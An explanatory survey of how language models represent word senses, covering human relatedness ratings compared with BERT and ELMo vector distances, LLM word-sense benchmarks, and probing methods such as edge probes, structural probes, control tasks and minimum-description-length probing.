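Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, collected ratings for 112 ambiguous English words. Each word appears in four sentences, two for each of two meanings, and in most cases the sentences differ in only one word, as in "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". The four sentences make six pairs per word, or 672 in all. Seventy-seven participants from a university's student pool rated how related the word's two uses in each pair were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning").

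The median rating was 4 for pairs with the same sense. For pairs with different senses, it was 0 for homonyms, such as "bat", and 2 for polysemes, such as "lamb" (the animal and its meat). Trott and Bergen counted a word as a homonym if dictionaries gave its two meanings separate entries.

They then measured the cosine distance between the word's vectors, separately for BERT and ELMo, and compared the distances with the average ratings using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two lists put the pairs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and -1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was -0.58 for BERT and -0.53 for ELMo, negative because a larger distance should go with a lower rating. On average, a participant's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the mean of everyone else's, so the distances matched the consensus much less closely than a typical participant's ratings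 did.

Together, the two models' distances accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings. Two dictionary labels (same or different sense, homonym or polyseme) accounted for 66%, and the labels and distances combined accounted for 71%. So the distances contained some information that the labels lacked. For instance, "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" are much closer in meaning than "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere", although both pairs have the same label.

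The distances between different senses were larger than those between identical ones. But the distances between the unrelated senses of homonyms were not reliably larger than those between the related senses of polysemes, although this distinction mattered a lot to the participants.

Trott and Bergen also found that ratings predicted from distance were too low for same-sense pairs and too high for different senses of homonyms. They suggest that people sort uses into rough categories, which shrinks differences within a sense and exaggerates differences between senses. That may be right, but any weak predictor would produce some of this pattern. If the distances held no information, the best prediction for every pair would be the average rating, which is too low for same-sense pairs and too high for homonyms. The wording of the scale, with "same meaning" at one end, may also have encouraged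 extreme ratings.

### Distances between average vectors

Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, compared whole senses instead of single uses. They showed students the WordNet definitions of a word's senses, with example sentences, and asked them to arrange the senses on a screen with related ones close together. For BERT, they measured the cosine distances between the average vectors (centroids) of the senses in SemCor.

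The study covered only 32 words. Across all of them, the correlation between how close two senses were in BERT and how close people placed them on the screen was 0.565 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.66), compared with about 0.06 for random arrangements. The paper also contains a correlation of 0.85, but it appears in a discussion of two example words, "table" and "cover". Its interval, 0.64 to 0.94, is about as wide as one would expect from 18 pairs of senses. The 0.565 figure is the better guide because it is based on 189 pairs from all 32 words.

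In SemCor, unlike in RAW-C, the unrelated senses of homonyms were clearly further apart in BERT than related senses. Trott and Bergen attribute the difference to the sentences. SemCor consists of ordinary text, where a passage about a table of figures differs from one about furniture in much more than a single word, so part of the distance between two senses may reflect the topics they occur with. Comparing averages instead of single uses probably also contributed to the clearer result.

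Nair and colleagues also tried a measure that can weight coordinates differently. They trained a classifier to identify a word's sense from its BERT vector and counted how often it mistook one sense for another. On the 20 words with enough data, these confusions correlated with people's judgments at 0.649, compared with 0.518 for cosine similarity on the same words. The vectors seem to contain more of the information people respond to than cosine similarity captures, though the classifier had the advantage of learning from sense labels.

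### Asking a model to choose a definition

*Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 chatbot models a sentence, a word from it and the word's WordNet definitions, and told them to write out the correct definition. For "building" in "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking", the choices were a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the construction business and the occupants of a building.

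GPT-4o scored highest among the chatbot models on each of the four tests, although Meconi and colleagues gave the news sentences to only four of the 16 models. ConSeC, in the table below, is a transformer-based system trained specifically to choose word senses.

| Test | Items | GPT-4o (F1) | ConSeC (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 4,917 | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| Newly labelled news sentences | 5,549 | 84.3 | 82.2 |
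| Sentences from 42 subject areas | 370 | 76.8 | 56.6 |
| Hard set | 476 | 45.6 | 7.4 |

Always choosing a word's most frequent sense would score 65.2 on the main test.

The hard set makes the specialised system look worse than it is, because it consists of cases that earlier specialised systems all got wrong. On the main test without those cases, ConSeC scored 88.5 and GPT-4o scored 85.0. Still, GPT-4o's 45.6 on the hard set shows that a much larger model also gets many of these cases wrong. The news sentences give a fairer comparison of the two systems, because Meconi and colleagues labelled them for this study, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

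A model can also score well without comparing the definitions, because WordNet generally lists common senses first and choosing an early option would often give the right answer. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the options, the average score of the 16 models on the main test fell from 76.5 to 74.7. GPT-4o lost only one point, but the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, fell from 56.3 to 40.4. Much of that model's apparent knowledge of word senses was therefore a preference for early options.

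The wording of the prompt also mattered. Across 20 versions, the best and worst differed by about five points on average. Adding the sentences before and after the target sentence made little difference to most models.

### The gap to an expert

On a random sample of the main test, an expert in word meaning scored 91.25 and GPT-4o scored 82.5. The expert made 35 mistakes and the model made 70, which implies a sample of 400 items.

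A second expert, who did not know who had made which mistakes, then sorted them into serious ones and borderline ones that depended on WordNet's fine distinctions. GPT-4o made twice as many mistakes as the first expert overall, but Meconi and colleagues report that 25 of its mistakes were serious, compared with only 2 of the expert's. In a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street", for example, GPT-4o chose the definition of "start" as jumping in surprise. Serious mistakes made up only about 6% of GPT-4o's answers.

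The borderline cases are better evidence about the dictionary than about the model. GPT-4o made 45 mistakes on these cases, and the human expert made the same mistake in only a third of them. If a specialist and a model both get fine distinctions wrong, but mostly different ones, the "correct" label in those cases is partly a matter of opinion.

Meconi and colleagues had models explain a word's meaning in their own words, and an expert judged the explanations. On sentences from the main test, 96% of GPT-4o's explanations were good. The highest score on any of the tests was 98%, by Llama-3.3-70B on the news sentences. On the 42 subject areas, GPT-4o led by 97% to 84%, but those percentages are consistent with a sample of only 37 sentences, which would make the gap five answers.

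The definition task forces GPT-4o to choose whether "bank" in a sentence refers to the institution or its building, while a good explanation can leave this open. The higher score for explanations (96%, compared with 82% for definitions) therefore does not mean that GPT-4o understands words better when it is free to explain them. It made serious mistakes in 6% of the definition task, and 4% of its explanations fell short, so the two tests agree fairly well once the borderline cases are set aside.

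Producing new uses of a word was a little harder. When asked for three new sentences using the word in the same sense, GPT-4o succeeded about 93% of the time on the main test. However, in a third of all cases, at least one sentence closely copied the pattern of the original.

### Judging how plausible a sense is

A sentence often leaves a word's meaning open. In January 2026, SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, tested systems on short stories written to be ambiguous in this way. For example, three sentences might describe Ana's morning, the fourth might be "She waited at the bank", and an optional fifth might mention her fishing rod. The system must predict how plausible people find the riverside sense, on a scale from 1 to 5.

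The stories come from *AmbiStory*, for which Gehring and Roth collected 19,701 human ratings, at least five for each combination of story and sense. The competition scored systems on accuracy and on rank correlation with the average human ratings. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within one standard deviation of the average rating, or within one point if the standard deviation was less than one. Accuracy alone would be too generous, since a system that always answered 3 would be right whenever the average lay between 2 and 4.

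The winning system had an accuracy of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.86. Islam and Erana (2026) came fourth and, in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, published scores for individual models on the development data. The table gives the results when the model rated both senses of the word in a single prompt, which usually worked best.

| Model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.74 |
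| GPT-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average of ten models over three kinds of prompt | 0.93 | 0.86 |

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

GPT-5.1 did only slightly better than GPT-4o, and averaging the ratings of several models helped far more than using a stronger one. Even the three weakest models, averaged together, matched the best single model. Islam and Erana attribute this to disagreement among the human raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.506 for these ratings. In 17–18% of cases, one person called a sense impossible and another called it the only possible one. A model that gives a rating of 2 where the human average is 3.5 may be interpreting the story as some of the raters did. Averaging removes these individual differences from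 both the model and human ratings, so a single model's lower score is weak evidence that it has misunderstood the word.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the combined score of six of the ten models. Islam and Erana suspect that it leads models to analyse the story more than the human raters did.

### Rarer senses

Most words in ordinary text carry one of their common meanings, so a high average score can hide failures on rarer ones. BabelNet, a large multilingual dictionary database, lists 49 meanings for "bank" (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026, *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*). These include an aircraft's tilt in a turn and the slope of a road on a bend.

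In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, Navigli (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that models tend to default to frequent meanings and miss rare or subtle ones. The problem shows up in translation because another language often has a different word for each sense. On a test of ambiguous words, GPT-4 chose a suitable translation about 70% of the time, and about 60% in some languages.

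Navigli also describes an experiment by Yae and colleagues that replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one and kept the original senses as options. Given "She took the money to the blick", a model would have to rely on the context alone. GPT-4's accuracy fell to about 56%, from about 70% with real words. Navigli takes this as a sign that models rely partly on prior information about a word and how often it has each sense. This reliance helps when the context is vague, because the most common sense is then the best guess, but it causes errors when the context clearly points to a rare sense and the model still chooses the common one.

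These results concern GPT-4, a model from 2023, and more recent work suggests that training can reduce the weakness. Sumanathilaka and colleagues trained small models on about 100,000 examples from FEWS, a dataset rich in less common words, with reasoning that drew on the neighbouring words. Two models with 4 billion parameters then performed about as well as GPT-4-Turbo did without special training. This fits the findings of *RoDEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models and traced wrong choices to incomplete knowledge of a word's senses. A model that has never learned that "bank" can mean a tilt will struggle to recognise that meaning from context, even if it processes the rest of the sentence well.

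### When a model's ratings and its vectors disagree

A 2024 study by Capone and colleagues, *Lost in Disambiguation*, made both kinds of comparison. They asked chatbot models to rate how similar a word's meanings were in different contexts, and they also measured the cosine similarity of the models' own vectors for the word. The models' ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings but did not correlate with the vector similarities.

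If the distance between vectors measures similarity of meaning, then two uses of "bank" with nearby vectors have nearly the same meaning in the model, and the model should rate them as similar. If its ratings do not follow the distances, then either the distances are a poor measure of the meaning the model uses, or the ratings come from something other than comparing those two vectors.

These numbers are compatible, because two measures can each correlate at 0.5 with human ratings and not at all with each other if they capture different parts of what people respond to. Vector distances might follow the topic of the sentences, while the model's stated ratings draw on general knowledge of which senses a word has. Or the model may use the word's vectors, but only a few directions in them that barely affect the cosine. In either case, finding "bank" at almost the same point in two sentences would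 not show that the model treats the two meanings as the same.

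## What probing classifiers find in token vectors

Cosine similarity can miss information that lies along only a few directions of a vector. A probe avoids this because it learns from labelled examples which directions matter. Researchers have trained probes to find word senses, grammar, the properties of neighbouring words and the state of objects in a story. All of these can help settle what a word means in its sentence.

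### How a probing study works

A typical probing study has six steps:

1. Choose a property that people can label, such as whether a noun is animate (a person or an animal) or inanimate.
2. Collect labelled sentences, with about as many of one label as of the other, so that guessing gains little.
3. Freeze the model, run the sentences through it and save the vector at the chosen word after one layer.
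4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector.
5. Test the classifier on new sentences, preferably with new words. If "lawyer" appears in both training and testing, the probe may have learned only that vectors for "lawyer" go with the label "animate".
6. Repeat the procedure for other layers and for a baseline, such as static embeddings.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest probes. It multiplies each number in the vector v by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

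p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

In a made-up example, p is the probability that "bank" means a riverside, vectors have three numbers, and training has produced the weights w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −0.5. In "She rowed to the river bank", the vector at "bank" is (1.5, 0.5, 3). The weighted sum plus b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p is 0.88. In "She took the money to the bank", the vector is (0.2, 1.1, 3), the total is −1.2 and p is 0.23. The probe classifies both correctly, even though the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.91. They are similar mainly because of their large third number, which has a weight of 0 in the probe.

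Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the average penalty, −log(probability of the correct label). The penalty is 0.13 for the first sentence and 0.26 for the second, where the correct label, "money", has a probability of 0.77.

A probe for "bank" covers a single word, so it cannot be tested on new words. The test sentences should at least contain context clues that are absent from the training sentences. If every riverside example in training contains "river", the test set should also include riverside sentences that mention fishing or mud instead.

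### Grammar, roles and the order of layers

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when researchers trained probes on static embeddings. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts eight kinds of linguistic analysis into a common format called edge probing. The probe predicts a label for one or two marked stretches of text, using only their vectors. In "Mary pushed John", it might receive the vectors at "pushed" and "Mary" and have to predict that Mary does the pushing. Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

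To measure what context adds, Tenney and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on static embeddings. The table gives some of their results for BERT-large, a 24-layer version of BERT. The last column gives the improvement from context as a share of the gap between the static score and 100.

| Property | Static (F1) | In context (F1) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
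| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 76.5 | 92.3 | 67% |
| Coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
| Type of name (person, place, organisation) | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Attributes of participants, first dataset | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Attributes of participants, second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |

Tenney and colleagues tested four models and concluded that context improves performance on grammatical tasks more than on tasks about meaning. The contrast is less clear for BERT-large, where context closed about two thirds of the gap for semantic roles and coreference, not far below the figures for grammar. Context helped much less with fine-grained attributes, such as whether the person pushing was aware of doing so. People may also disagree about such attributes, in which case no vector could bring the score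 close to 100.

Much of the added information came from nearby words. When a probe on ELMo's static embeddings was also given one word on each side, it closed 72% of the gap to ELMo's full vectors. With two words on each side, it closed 79%. More distant words mattered more for coreference and for the attributes of participants.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, then used these tasks to locate each kind of information in BERT's layers in two ways. First, they trained each probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers, with the weights learned during training, and calculated the average layer number under those weights. Second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and averaged the layer numbers weighted by how much each new layer improved the score. If the scores were 80, 88, 90 and 90 as layers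 0, 1, 2 and 3 were added, the gains would be 8, 2 and 0, and the average layer would be (1 × 8 + 2 × 2)/10 = 1.2.

On both measures, part of speech came earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference. Older language software performed these analyses in much the same order. But the layer numbers differed greatly between the two measures. In BERT-large, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think superficial cues are enough for most examples, so only the harder ones need the later layers. They also found that grammatical information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network.

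Later work suggests these stages overlap. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the mixture measure on a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT. The weights mostly rose and fell smoothly from one layer to the next, even though the probe had no information about the layers' order. This suggests the models add and remove information gradually.

Tenney and colleagues' study of BERT's layers includes the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", in which "toronto" is ambiguous. Probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. After the probes identified it as the thing that "he" had smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues say that BERT used the word's role to revise its type. However, the probes show only the order of the two changes, and both could have had a common cause, such as the word "playoffs".

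### Sentence structure as distance

Edge probing labels one or two stretches of text at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the structure of the whole sentence. Linguists draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them.

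In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one who has no food. The syntax tree captures this by placing "chef" one link from "was" and "store" four links away. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses this sentence to explain why a language model might benefit from tracking structure. After this sentence, a story is more likely to continue with the chef buying ingredients than with the chef leaving to find a better-stocked shop.

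The probe is a matrix B that transforms every token vector h. The squared distance between two transformed vectors should equal the distance between the words in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

Training finds the B that minimises the average difference between the two sides over sentences whose trees people have drawn.

Squared distances suit trees. The path from "was" to "store" runs through "chef", with one link before it and three after, so the distance in the tree is 1 + 3 = 4. By Pythagoras' theorem, squared distances add up in the same way if the steps are at right angles. With "was" at (0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0) and "store" at (1, √3), the squared distances are 1, 3 and 4, matching the distances in the tree.

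Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and ELMo but not for their baselines, which included ELMo's vectors before any context was added, so the probe could not succeed by learning from the labelled trees alone. Syntactic structure would help to separate the words that affect the meaning of a word like "bank" from those that are merely nearby.

### What a vector holds about other words

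The vector at one word can also carry information about other words in the sentence. Klafka and Ettinger (2020, *Spying on your neighbors*) measured this with five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained probes to predict a property of one word from the vector at another, for example whether the subject is animate from the vector at "questioned". They chose the sentences so that static embeddings of the other words gave no information about that property.

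In BERT's last layer, the vectors at all five positions held a great deal of information about whether each noun was singular or plural and whether it was animate. They held much less about gender. Probes identified the subject's gender almost perfectly from the subject's own vector, but with only about 75% accuracy from the other words' vectors. In the original GPT, a decoder, only the vectors at the subject and later positions held information about the subject, because the attention mask stops each position from using later ones.

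The results for BERT and GPT stayed much the same when Klafka and Ettinger moved the words further apart by inserting phrases such as "who was hungry" after the subject and "angry and competent" before the object.

They also tested whether a probe could identify which of 30 nouns was the subject. Using BERT's vectors, it did far better than chance at every position but was far from perfect. So a vector seems to carry general features of its neighbours more reliably than their identity. This partly answers the worry that the vector at "bank" might only store a copy of the word "river". However, each test used only 100 target words and 4,000 training sentences, so most of the test words had probably appeared in the probes' training data. A probe could have learned roughly which nouns go with each label without learning to detect animacy in general.

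*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (October 2025) applied these tests to newer decoders and to versions of them that can also attend to later words. Its main model was Sheared-Llama, with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows how often a probe on the last layer correctly identified whether the subject was animate. "The lawyer questioned the judge" represents all the sentences tested.

| Model | The | lawyer | questioned | the | judge |
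|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 94.2% | 100% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Sheared-Llama | 54.7% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Sheared-Llama, two-way attention | 97.6% | 97.6% | 91.6% | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Sheared-Llama, two-way attention and contrastive training | 98.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| BERT-base, each word on its own | 50.7% | 100% | 51.9% | 50.7% | 52.7% |

The last row is a control in which BERT received each word alone. At every position except the subject, the probe did no better than guessing, so the high scores elsewhere in the table must come from information that attention moved between positions.

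Removing the mask gave the first "The" access to the subject, but later words then held less information about it. The study concludes that two-way attention makes a model worse at using earlier context. The cause may instead be the short retraining that followed, because BERT has always had two-way attention and shows no such decline. Contrastive training, which teaches a model to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts different ones, reversed nearly all of the loss.

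The newer decoders also lack a weakness of the original GPT, whose vector at the object held surprisingly little information about the object itself. In Sheared-Llama and the larger Llama-2-7B, probes predicted the object's animacy from that position with 100% accuracy.

### Sentence patterns that carry meaning

Some sentence patterns add meaning of their own. "He fought his way to the top" describes movement, although "fight" is not a verb of movement. Linguists call such patterns constructions, and Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, probed for four of them in 800 sentences from fiction:

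- resultative: "She painted the wall red"
- caused motion: "He pushed the cart into the garage"
- ditransitive: "She gave him a book"
- way: "He fought his way to the top"

Linear probes classified token vectors by four equally common constructions, so guessing would score 25%. The probes scored about that in layer 1 but above 90% from layer 2 to layer 12, whether they were given the vector for the subject, the verb, the object or the special token that BERT places before every text. Measured without a probe, the four groups of vectors were furthest apart in layer 4.

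The jump between the first two layers looks too large. In the way construction, the object is the word "way". A probe on the object that recognised only this word would correctly classify the quarter of the sentences that use this construction and, by guessing, a third of the rest, or 50% in all. A score near 25% in layer 1 therefore suggests a problem with the measurement.

The high scores in later layers are also ambiguous. Liu and Wu found their sentences by searching for sequences of word classes, such as a verb followed by a possessive and "way", and then checked them by hand. Each construction therefore has its own typical sequence, so a probe could succeed by recognising the sequence without any information about what the construction means.

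### The state of described objects

The meaning of "the chest" in a story includes facts that change, such as whether the chest is open. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed for such facts in the encoder-decoder models BART and T5. They used two kinds of text. One describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other comes from a text adventure game with doors, keys and containers.

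For the beakers, a linear probe used the encoder's vectors at the opening description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", to predict what the beaker held after all the instructions. With T5's vectors, the probe was right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed and 64.9% for a probe on a model with random weights. The vectors at the opening description therefore held some information about events later in the text, which is possible because an encoder processes text in both directions.

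In the game, the probe on T5 got every tested fact right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for always choosing the most common state. It got all the facts about a situation right in only 53.8% of cases. Both models had received extra training on these kinds of text, but the probe still scored 74.1% on beakers and 94.3% in the game when T5 had not.

The information was in different places in the two tests. Probes could read a beaker's contents almost only from its own description, especially the colour word. In the game, probes scored only one to three percentage points lower when they read an object's state from mentions of a different object. They did better with an object's last mention than with its first (97.6% compared with 95.9% in T5), as expected if the vectors reflect what has happened so far in the story.

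### Where the meaning of a split word sits

All these studies need a vector for each word, but many words consist of several tokens. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything like "north" or "east". In a decoder, only the last of a word's token vectors can include information from the whole word.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied that last piece in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes at every layer to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. For most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens after the early layers. But at the last piece of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within those layers.

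Feucht and colleagues take this erasure as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. This would make sense, since "astern" is useless for understanding "northeastern". But their probes show only the loss, not that the word's meaning takes the place of its pieces, and the pieces might remain in a form that a linear probe trained mostly on other tokens cannot detect. In support of their explanation, Feucht and colleagues cite other studies that found facts about a subject such as the Space Needle concentrated at the last token of its name.

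They also used erasure to search for sequences of tokens that a model treats as words. A sequence scores higher when the probes become worse at identifying tokens inside it between layers 1 and 9, and lower when they become worse at identifying tokens outside it. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences found in Wikipedia articles were split words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of the split words in those articles. In Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names. Many others were longer phrases, perhaps because that model has a vocabulary four times as large and splits fewer words. Erasure is therefore visible on average but is a poor way to identify particular words.

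Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how a model combines the pieces of a split word, mostly without running any text through it. In GPT-2's first layer, part of the matching score between two positions depends only on which tokens are there, so they could calculate it directly from the model's weights. They did this for "iens" paired with each of the 50,257 tokens that might come before it. In one attention head, "sap" ranked first and "Al" second, which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head gave high scores to first names such as "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

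Over the whole vocabulary, that head ranked common token pairs above rare ones with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another part of the matching score depends only on position and is higher for nearby tokens. Together, these effects would move information about the pieces of a word to its last token in the first layer. They show where the head gets its information, but not how later layers use it.

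Where a word's meaning is located affects which vectors a probe should use. Liu and Wu used the first piece of each split word, which is reasonable in BERT because every piece can draw on the others, but would not suit a decoder, where the first piece has no access to the rest of the word. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* averaged the pieces, which in an ordinary Llama model mixes the vector at the end of the word with vectors from before the word was complete.

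### How much detail, and in which layers

A word's neighbours and grammatical role narrow down its meaning without fully settling it. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* also has tests that come closer to meaning itself, again with a comparison between words alone and words in sentences. These are the results for BERT-base:

| Property | Word alone | Word in its sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb's action has a natural end point (accuracy) | 74.8% | 82.9% |
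| Whether a verb describes a lasting activity or a state (accuracy) | 83.0% | 91.7% |
| How concrete the word is (correlation with human ratings) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| How much the word evokes sight, hearing and other senses (correlation with human ratings) | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Context improved all four predictions, but the word alone already accounted for most of the success. In predicting concreteness, the share of variation accounted for (the squared correlation) rose from about 50% to 67% with context.

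Probes were much worse at detecting whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. A probe using cosine similarity classified 62% of pairs correctly for BERT-base, 58% for Sheared-Llama and 54% for Llama-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The test had only 280 pairs, so each figure could easily be off by six points. Contrastive training raised the accuracy for Sheared-Llama to 65%.

This seems to conflict with the probe on GPT-2's sense-selective neurons, which identified senses with 91% accuracy. But that probe could learn what separates the two senses of particular words. A probe that compares senses in general needs a rule that works for every word, and the directions that separate the riverside and institution senses of "bank" may be quite different from those that separate the animal and computer device senses of "mouse". The sense of "bank" could then be easy to read only for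 a probe trained on examples of "bank".

Across these studies, probes identify broad categories most reliably. From an encoder's vector for "bank", a probe could probably predict almost without error that the word is a noun and whether the subject of the sentence is animate. It would be less accurate at predicting which noun is the subject, or properties that vary by degree, such as concreteness.

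What probes find also varies by layer, but the studies used models of different depths, so only the rough order can be compared. Word pieces start to combine in the first layer of GPT-2, and information about the separate pieces fades within about the first nine of Llama-2-7b's 32 layers. In BERT, part of speech becomes readable in earlier layers than semantic roles and coreference. Word senses were clearest in the middle layers of DeBERTa-v3 and in layers 9 to 11 of BERT. The weak results for comparing senses in the Llama models come from the last layer alone, so their middle layers may well hold more information about sense.

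## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it can pick up patterns that the model never learned. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to label every vector for "walk" as a verb. This probe will often be right, but its accuracy does not show whether the model distinguishes "a walk" from "to walk".

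### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise by giving it a task that offers nothing else to learn. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. "Walk" might become an adjective and "bank" a preposition.
2. Relabel the text so that each word carries its random tag wherever it occurs.
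3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these tags, and test it on new sentences.

The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. On words that were not in the training sentences, it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to the first contextual layer of ELMo, using 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. They compared a linear probe with small neural networks, whose hidden layer lets them learn more complicated rules.

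| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags but 21.6 points better on the random ones, so its extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes by randomly switching off parts of them during training, left the large probe's selectivity at about 4.

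A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real tags, but it didn't necessarily do so. Selectivity also depends on the vectors. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the real tags with ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than with the first, but it was more selective (31.4), so its accuracy on random tags must have been about 65%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe did better on the real task with the first layer because that layer makes words easier to recognise, not necessarily because it represents parts of speech better.

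*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper gave contrary evidence. If the model makes the words easy to recognise, a high score on random tags can't be attributed to the probe alone.

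Control tasks of this kind don't work for a probe that separates the senses of a single word such as "bank", because every example contains that word and would get the same random tag. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design controls for properties that don't belong to individual words. One option is to attach the random labels to whatever else the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for position in this way. Its probes predicted which vectors from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run, and vectors from early positions succeeded more often. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had detected more than position. For "bank", an experimenter could give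 one random label to all sentences containing "river", another to all those containing "loan", and so on.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

A probe may reach the same accuracy on two tasks but need much more training on one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes this effort. Suppose Alice has a set of vectors with their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send it, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.07 bits when p is 0.95.

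Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the labels go out in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe, both of them train the same probe on it, and they use that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total, called the online codelength, is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number of examples sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on those examples. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block held 0.1% of the data and the last held half.

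Suppose eight sentences contain "bank" in one of two senses, and they are split into blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If the probe then gives the correct senses a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, the total is 2 + 0.64 + 0.30, or about 2.9 bits. For a probe that learns more slowly and gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 2 + 2 + 1.29, or about 5.3 bits. Both probes might be perfectly accurate after training on all eight sentences, but the codelength shows which labels were easier to learn.

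Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| Vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

With static embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is probably because a random tag depends only on the word, while "walk" can be a noun or a verb, and a static embedding can't show which. Yet the real tags needed far fewer bits, presumably because words with the same part of speech have similar static embeddings, so the probe could generalise from a few examples.

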